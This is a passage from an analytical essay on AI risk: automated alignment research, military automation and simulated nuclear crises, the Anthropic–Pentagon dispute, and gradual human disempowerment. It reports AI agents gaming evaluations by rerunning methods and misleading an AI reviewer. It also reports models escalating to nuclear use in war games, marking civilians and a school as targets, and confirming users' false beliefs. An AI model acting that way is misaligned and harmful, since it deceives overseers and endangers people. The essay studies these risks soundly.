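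The same study supports the more hopeful view. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had raised, it was correct 81.8 percent of the time, and replacing one person on a panel with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. An owner can also run an AI system on thousands of test cases and retrain it if it fails, options that no employer has with a person. The principal-agent argument therefore gives good reason to expect limited losses as long as owners keep human experts, independent checks and a way to manage without the system, but much weaker reason once competition has led them to give these up.

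### Using AI to strengthen supervision

In the capacity example, only people could supervise. If AI systems can do much of this work, supervision might grow as fast as the output that needs it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can correct known faults in other AI models, which is an important part of supervision.

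The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults in smaller models, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes, check its scores on several safety tests and try again. A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the method with the best scores also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

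The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours each. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a developer could afford far more of this work than before.

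In a smaller trial, the agent was weaker than the model it was correcting. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72 percent. This matters because people may need to use AI systems they already trust to supervise newer and more capable ones.

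Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance, but eight attempts involved misleading the AI reviewer that approved methods. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. The agents and the system that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that an agent more strongly driven to score highly might manipulate the evaluation itself.

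The study covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure. It didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only after a system has worked on something for days, so each test would take much longer than these half-hour experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because developers get quicker feedback on capability.

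A test will show when a method fails to reduce a known fault, but there may be no test for whether a system will stay honest once nobody can check its work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI reviewers notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then build a more capable system in the mistaken belief that they had made it safe.

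## Military competition and decisions faster than people can make them

Military rivalry is the hardest competitive pressure to escape in these stories. A government could stop all its firms at once from cutting back on supervision to keep up with each other, but rival states have no such authority above them, and a state that falls behind risks losing a war as well as income. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a country that shut down its automated economy while its rivals kept theirs running would become militarily irrelevant. Its leaders can see good forecasts from their AI systems of what would happen if they stopped and China didn't, so they carry on.

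The same country does adopt new safety rules, but it can tell in advance whether a proposal would make it less competitive, and it strongly prefers those that wouldn't. A safety measure that would put it at a real military disadvantage is much less likely to be adopted, however useful it might be.

### Speed, scale and industry

Military rivalry pushes people out of decisions in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

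The most obvious pressure is speed. In the 2021 story, the armed forces expect automated systems to manage drones in battles between machines, because people won't be able to follow the fighting. Suppose radar picks up attacking drones 2 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, which gives the defenders 40 seconds. An officer who needs 10 seconds to check each drone can check four before they arrive. If the attacker's next model flies twice as fast, the officer can check only two.

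The number of drones is a problem even if they don't get any faster. If 200 arrive together, the defenders need 50 officers or a system that fires without human approval. An army can hire more officers up to a point, but the story involves billions of drones, far more than any army could check by hand. Extra officers also don't help against a weapon that arrives before anyone can finish a single check.

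The industrial base behind the forces matters over months and years. Suppose two countries make the same number of drones. One automates its factories and purchasing, and its output doubles every year. The other has people check each design and contract, and its output grows by 10 percent a year. After three years the first country makes six times as many drones as the second. The second country would probably lose a long war, even though nobody there had to decide anything in seconds. In Christiano's story, automated procurement systems end up buying weapons from fully automated contractors, and the people in charge of the army no longer understand it.

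Armies could reduce the pressure for speed by allowing automatic fire only against incoming weapons, or by keeping their forces far enough apart that officers have time to think. Neither measure would reduce the industrial pressure, because the industrial gap between rivals opens in peacetime and in ordinary factories. Military rivalry therefore also makes it harder to slow down the civilian economy.

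### The flash war

Speed is most dangerous where one decision can start a war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In the first version of this "flash war", each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies if the system detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, teams of people monitor the systems' reports and have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. One system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the resulting war also kills everyone.

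The people make little difference because their only information comes from the machine and they have orders to act on it. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but has a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm each year, while the chance of a real attack is 0.1 percent a year. About 99 percent of alarms will be false, so an officer who knew this would have good reason to wait. But if the officer must retaliate after any alarm, the chance of an accidental war is still 10 percent a year, the same as with no officer.

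The officer might also have a second, independent sensor that confirms 90 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms. If the officer may retaliate only when both sensors report an attack, the chance of an accidental war falls to 0.1 percent a year. The officer is useful here because they have other evidence and permission to act on it. But one real attack in ten would go unanswered, and a government that expects its enemy to exploit this may drop the second check.

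Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported a handful of American missiles. He had other evidence to weigh against the alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch, so he reported a malfunction. His doubts wouldn't have helped anyone if he had passed on the alarm as an attack.

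Deterrence gives governments a reason to remove this kind of discretion, because a threat works better if the enemy believes nobody will hesitate to carry it out. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

Better warning systems would make a flash war less likely, but Critch regards mutual threats as a cause too. Countries that trusted each other more, or had a reliable way to end a crisis, might survive the same malfunction. He also thinks slower wars give people more chances to make peace. But he can imagine a slow war that kills everyone, in which both sides reluctantly build more and more robots to target each other's citizens and leaders. Although a flash war would be sudden, countries could create the conditions for it gradually,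 by automating one part of their defences at a time.

### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI would behave in a crisis, researchers have had language models play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, according to Payne. He also describes a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers presented the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

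Payne wanted to study longer crises, in which reputation matters. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

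In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
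| Threatened a strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The models never used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. In one game it spent 18 turns mostly showing restraint and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the next.

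The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. Only that player was told the change was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began when an accident replaced a slightly less extreme choice. As in the flash war, the malfunction was catastrophic because the two sides had already escalated so far. Early in a crisis, the same accident might have turned a minor military move into a larger one.

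The rules favoured escalation, so these percentages don't measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, players were told that their opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so we don't know how often they would have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence, and that newer models may behave differently. He also couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

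The games do show that a model's restraint in one situation may not carry over to another. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. But the model became most aggressive when time was short, which is when commanders are most likely to rely on a machine. An army should therefore test its systems under realistic time pressure, with the information and authority they would have in actual use.

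### How far armed forces have gone

The United States has made speed an explicit goal. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, described military AI as a race and told senior officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The department wants to give its forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any internal requirement not set by law. One of its projects will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

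The memo also directs officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effects. A unit can raise its usage figures by handing more decisions to AI, even if the decisions don't improve. The effect on missions is a better measure but harder to judge in peacetime, so usage may end up counting for more.

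These are orders and plans, and units may change more slowly. Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions* describes a new team to design long-range targeting and strike processes. Defense Daily has also reported a former Ukrainian adviser's view that drones still lack full autonomy.

American policy has not required a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09, revised in 2023) calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It allows fully autonomous weapons, though many need approval from senior officials. The January memo sets no standard for human judgement, but it orders officials to bring existing AI policy into line with its goals.

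China told United Nations talks in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they started, so the ban would have affected few weapons an army would want. Both countries' positions therefore leave plenty of room to automate the steps that lead up to a strike.

Commercial models can already attempt one of these steps, although not reliably. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the evaluation firm Vals AI showed leading models computer-generated drone views of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36 percent, but this rose to 82 percent when the researchers claimed the exercise was a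 video game.

Opus 5.5 also drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. In a second test, which used satellite photographs of Minab, Iran, Opus 5.5 marked a school next to a military compound in 69 percent of its responses. OpenAI's models never marked the school. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

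An officer could reject a wrong box, but one with a few seconds for each image would have little chance of noticing that a building was a school. The test doesn't show that any army uses these models to choose targets.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The January memo also told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This demand was central to a dispute with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon already used. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the company wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon said a private supplier shouldn't dictate how it used technology it had acquired. Anthropic's objection was partly technical. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the company considers today's models too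 unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, on 27 February, President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. These actions threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

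Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority didn't dispute Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law behind this designation doesn't require a bad motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

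Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were already deploying other advanced models adapted for military use. *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* (Annett and Giordano) describes plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

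This looks like good evidence for Critch's claim that if one competitor refuses, another takes its place. The Pentagon expected to replace Anthropic for classified work within about eight months of Trump's order. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon will be free to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin accepted. The company could regain access to defence contractors without getting the limits it wanted.

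But the evidence is weaker for the two uses that Anthropic refused. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms hold, a major rival has taken on the general work without agreeing to everything Anthropic refused. Outsiders can't easily tell how the terms fit with the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, or whether "directing" a weapon includes recommending its targets.

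A shared refusal is also fragile. Suppose each capable supplier independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all of them refuse is 34 percent with three suppliers and 17 percent with five. Some models have public weights, so an army could run them without asking the developer. One firm's refusal is therefore most likely to change the outcome when few others can do the work, or when others respond by adopting the same limit.

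The dispute doesn't show the effect of competition alone, because the government took its business elsewhere and also tried to penalise Anthropic across the whole defence industry for refusing. That may discourage other suppliers from refusing, even if no rival would have undercut them. Anthropic also didn't refuse all government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that in December the company was offering a cybersecurity model to vetted teams in the American public sector.

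Anthropic's rules, announced in October, forbid using Claude to build targeting software, yet in the Vals AI results its models were among the most likely to mark targets. These restrictions were in the company's contracts and policies, and the model itself might have done little to stop a customer who ignored them.

### Why armed forces might keep people in charge

Commanders have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that may not do what they expect. It could hit their own troops, start a battle they didn't want or fail when they need it. The Pentagon made a similar argument against Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at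 one agency, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems.

In this case, though, distrust led the Pentagon to choose a different model rather than to automate less. The Pentagon worried that a system would disobey, while Anthropic worried that a system would follow orders and make a lethal mistake. An army that cares mainly about disobedience could end up with obedient weapons that still mistake a school for a military target. Commanders will probably be more cautious about mistakes that endanger their own forces.

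Nuclear launch is the strongest counterexample. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make it. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike loses relatively little by waiting, since it can still retaliate hours later. But in defence against a swarm of drones, waiting even a minute may mean losing. Governments could therefore keep people in more decisions by building forces that can survive an attack, although this costs money and the enemy may look for ways around it.

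A secure nuclear arsenal also weakens the claim that a country which stopped its machines would become militarily irrelevant. The country might still deter an invasion even if it fell far behind in drones and factories. That protection would disappear if a rival's AI could find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The arsenal would also do little against smaller attacks that nobody believes a government would answer with nuclear weapons.

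Keeping people in charge of the launch may not be enough either. Payne expects AI to become more involved in choosing targets, judging how far a crisis has escalated and communicating with the enemy. A president who relied on it for all three would still make the final decision, but would have little independent evidence that an attack was under way, like the officers in the second version of the flash war.

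## How people lose economic, political and cultural leverage

Most people influence governments and companies partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this need without anyone setting out to weaken people.

People make institutions serve them explicitly through votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly because institutions need them. A government that wants a productive economy has to keep its people healthy and educated, whether or not its leaders care about them. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It has often failed to prevent atrocities, but even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which left those people some influence and limited how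 long a regime could neglect basic needs.

People could lose economic, political and cultural leverage even if no AI system seeks power. The argument for this rests on reasoning and historical comparison rather than new data. The version at ICML, a machine learning conference, was a position paper titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

### Workers and consumers

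Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers' pay makes up about 60 percent. People earn money by making things that other people want, then spend it on things they want themselves. If AI does the work, employers no longer pay that money out as wages. Strikes also lose their force once an employer can operate without the strikers, and an industry that people refuse to join for moral reasons can use AI instead.

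Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of GDP as remarkably stable for over a century, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official American data in which the share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. American workers and consumers kept a great deal of influence during those years, so a moderate fall in labour's share doesn't by itself show that people are losing control.

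People may lose economic importance before machines can do their jobs. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to spend five years learning a language, and an agency has less reason to train her. With fewer good translators, customers turn to AI sooner. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few such obligations for AI.

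Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. Decades later it produces 2,000, and the same number of households buy 140. Each household buys twice as much on average, but household spending now directs only 7 percent of production. The rest might go into computing infrastructure and other projects that nobody asked for. People living through this relative disempowerment might feel richer every year.

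In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only people use. Entertainment could stay cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

### What happens to wages

Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. Suppose each worker has m machines, labour's share is s, and output per worker is m^(1 − s). The wage is then s × m^(1 − s). Automating more tasks lowers s. The table uses arbitrary units.

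| Labour's share | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 45% | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With 10 machines per worker, some automation raises the wage slightly because total output grows, but further automation cuts it sharply. If the number of machines rises to 100 per worker as automation proceeds, the wage is still four times its starting level when the human share of the work has fallen to 10 percent. Wages therefore depend on whether the number of machines grows fast enough to make up for the shrinking range of human work. When the human share is 1 percent, even 100 machines per worker aren't enough to make up for it.

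*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a wage curve inspired by simulations that the economists Korinek and Suh published in 2024. In this scenario, the tasks that only people can do shrink to nothing within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so years of rising pay wouldn't show that workers are safe.

The American economy may still be on the rising part of such a curve. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would raise average wages but lower labour's share of income, although some sectors could lose and inequality could grow. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily employers switch between workers and AI when their relative costs change. In the model, wages rise and labour's share falls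 if this elasticity is between 1 and 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is one third, the upper limit is 3. Above the upper limit, AI replaces workers so easily that more AI lowers their wages.

In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income survives extreme automation only if AI raises the value of the remaining human work at least as fast as human tasks disappear. Otherwise it collapses. If the number of human tasks falls by 20 percent a year, for example, the value of each remaining task has to grow by 25 percent a year to keep total labour income level.

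In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Suppose that computing power could otherwise produce $60,000 of goods a year, and that output per person is $100,000. The person earns $60,000, or 60 percent of output per person. If output per person grows to $10 million because there are far more computers, the person still earns $60,000, which is now 0.6 percent. Restrepo finds that labour's share of output falls towards zero even though wages don't. Workers in such an economy could live well, but a general strike would barely reduce its output.

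Productivity gains can take decades to raise wages. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. The new factories still needed British workers, who could therefore strike for better terms later. Workers replaced by AI couldn't count on having that leverage.

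Current employment figures show no collapse. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but the title of their update began "No Widespread Displacement". Irwin and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group as evidence that experienced workers in exposed jobs hadn't been affected. Employers may be using AI instead of hiring beginners, or they may be hiring fewer for other reasons, such as a downturn in the industries that use AI most. Either way, a gap among people starting their careers is much less than a general loss of workers' bargaining power. The gap would matter more if it lasted, because today's beginners would later be the people who know enough to check an AI system's work.

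### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

States have historically needed people's taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A ruler who wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies when they invested in education, and both became democracies about two generations later.

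To see how AI might affect taxation, suppose that GDP is 100 and that a government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 20 percent. These rates are invented, but governments generally tax labour more heavily. Suppose labour's share of GDP then falls from 60 to 10 percent while the tax rates stay the same.

| | Labour's share is 60% | Labour's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 3 |
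| Tax on capital income | 8 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 21 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government loses about a fifth of its revenue, but it could recover that if the economy grew by a quarter. Even then, it would depend less on workers than before, since taxes on wages would still provide only 14 percent of revenue. A slump that halved all wages would have cost the government 9 of its 26 units of revenue before the change, but would cost it only 1.5 of 21 afterwards.

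The government couldn't fix this by taxing wages more heavily. Irwin and colleagues quote Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP: L/(1 + εL), where L is labour's share of GDP and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of GDP to about 9 percent as labour's share falls from 60 percent to about 10 percent. A consumption tax would raise more, and it would still look like a tax on citizens. But if people lived on government payments, much of the revenue would be money the government had paid out to them.

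Rentier states offer a partial test of how AI could weaken people's political leverage. Their governments get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Untaxed citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI profits to face similar incentives.

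Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them little say in government.

Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. It had elections, independent courts and a working tax system before it found the oil, as most rich countries would before any AI boom. Having these institutions first may therefore matter more than where the money comes from. The effect of oil is also hard to separate from other causes of autocracy, because many oil states were autocracies before they had much oil income.

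The comparison with oil states fails in other ways too. An oil field can't move abroad, but AI companies can shift their profits to countries with lower taxes, so a government that depended on them might end up weaker than the companies rather than independent of everyone. On the other hand, Saudi Arabia still needs people to police its streets and staff its ministries, because oil can't do that work. A highly automated government may need its citizens even less than oil states do.

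Automated enforcement could reduce people's leverage the most. A government can't treat its soldiers and police, or their families, too badly, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order to shoot. Autonomous weapons would remove that check unless their makers designed them to reject some orders. AI surveillance could also help the authorities break up protests before they grow, weakening the threat of revolt that even dictators have to consider.

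Officials and judges also use discretion, and laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help. But this is less of a break with the past, because most people already need a lawyer for anything serious, and they can still vote out the politicians who passed the laws.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, to include beliefs, customs, values and art. They compare it to biological evolution, because ideas compete for attention and some spread better than others. An idea can spread well without being good for anyone, but until now every idea has needed people to keep it alive and pass it on, which has limited how harmful an idea could be and still survive. The Shakers, for example, a Christian group that requires celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost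 died out.

AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas too. If they did most of this, a belief could spread because AI systems repeat it easily, even if it ruined the people who held it. AI could also test millions of messages on people and keep the most persuasive ones, which would give people less time to learn to recognise a harmful idea.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional or hostile. Users posted these conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) attributes the spread to the AI training loop rather than to people. But people passed the pattern on at nearly every step, because they found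 it funny or alarming. The case shows that a pattern can travel between AI systems through training data, but not that it can spread without human interest.

Human culture might thrive and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose communities remain marginal in the countries around them. People could likewise make more music and films than ever while AI systems produced and selected most of what shaped public opinion.

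Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous of the three areas because the loss itself can keep people from noticing it. People notice when they can't find work, but a change in what they want may not feel like a loss. This is plausible for slow changes, but people do sometimes notice and resent how a technology has changed them. Many object, for example, to what social media has done to their own attention and their children's. The claim is also hard to test, because it could fit the evidence whether people complain or seem content.

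### How one loss causes another

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, so influence in one area can help people repair a loss in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread harm from one area to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Companies with large investments in AI already own most of the biggest social media sites, and they could use their profits and platforms to oppose limits on automation. Weaker limits would then increase their profits.

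Restoring people's leverage in one area can weaken it in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could again buy what they need, but workers who once funded the government would now depend on its payments, and officials could threaten to cut off critics. If people then gave the government power to protect culture from AI manipulation, the same officials would also influence what citizens heard about them. More direct democracy would limit the officials' power, but it would make policy more vulnerable to AI systems that influence voters' beliefs.

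These loops can also work in people's favour. Voters in many countries used elections to win labour laws and public pensions, which gave workers more money and time for politics. The loops are likely to harm people only if people lose leverage in several areas at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because the cause in every area is the same, AI that does human work better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

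### What conversations with an AI assistant can show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic staff did most of the work, and two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study measured "situational disempowerment", which is narrower than losing control over society. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars may still go where they want.

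A conversation rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly assessed its potential to distort that person's beliefs, judgements or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated that potential in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rating.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
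|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In the severe cases, Claude often confirmed people's existing beliefs, such as that government agents were following them. It also wrote complete messages for people to send to partners and relatives, and some of these people later said things like "it wasn't me". The confirmed cases are probably an undercount, because someone who regrets taking advice may never go back and say so. Even a rate of 0.076 percent would amount to 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total.

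In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were lower when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trained its model only on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse, much as the training in *Moloch's Bargain* rewarded misleading sales pitches. However, the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not strongly encourage or discourage answers with potential for distortion.

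The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Part of the rise may come from changes in who used Claude or who left ratings, but the researchers couldn't identify a cause.

None of this measures whether institutions still need people. A worker can have accurate beliefs, always act on her values, and still lose her job and bargaining power to AI. Someone who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two problems could be connected through work. If people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who don't, and their work reflects their values less, important decisions could drift away from what people want even before AI works alone. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same organisations over time and compare their decisions with what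 their members wanted, which they can't do with single conversations from one week.

### Whether ownership and votes are enough

People might keep control without working if everyone owned part of the AI economy and could vote on its rules. Shareholders already direct companies they don't work for, and pensioners vote.

If labour's share of income falls to zero, all income goes to whoever owns the machines, so people's economic leverage depends on how widely the machines are owned. If 100 people own them equally, they still receive all the income between them and can decide what the economy makes. If ten of them own everything, the other 90 lose their economic leverage. Most people could therefore become powerless even if the courts protected property rights perfectly. Humanity as a whole would lose control of the economy only if the owners also lost control of what they own.

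Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that wealthy owners can lose power when an economy changes quickly. England's landowners were far richer than its early industrialists, but the industrial revolution shifted power to the industrialists. If an owner's wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the economy grows by 30 percent, the owner's share of the economy falls to about an eighth of its original size after ten years. An owner who held shares in every company, including new ones, could avoid this decline. The argument therefore applies more strongly to people whose wealth is in houses or old firms than to a national fund that buys into the whole economy.

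Owners also need someone to carry out their instructions and protect their property. Otherwise they could end up like the investors in Part I of *What failure looks like*, with wealth on paper that they can't use. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Others have argued that people could become too weak to defend their property.

Retired people produce little and pay less tax than workers, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. This is good evidence that people can have political influence without being economically useful, but weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is economically useful. Pensioners today live among workers who expect to retire, and under governments that need those workers' cooperation.

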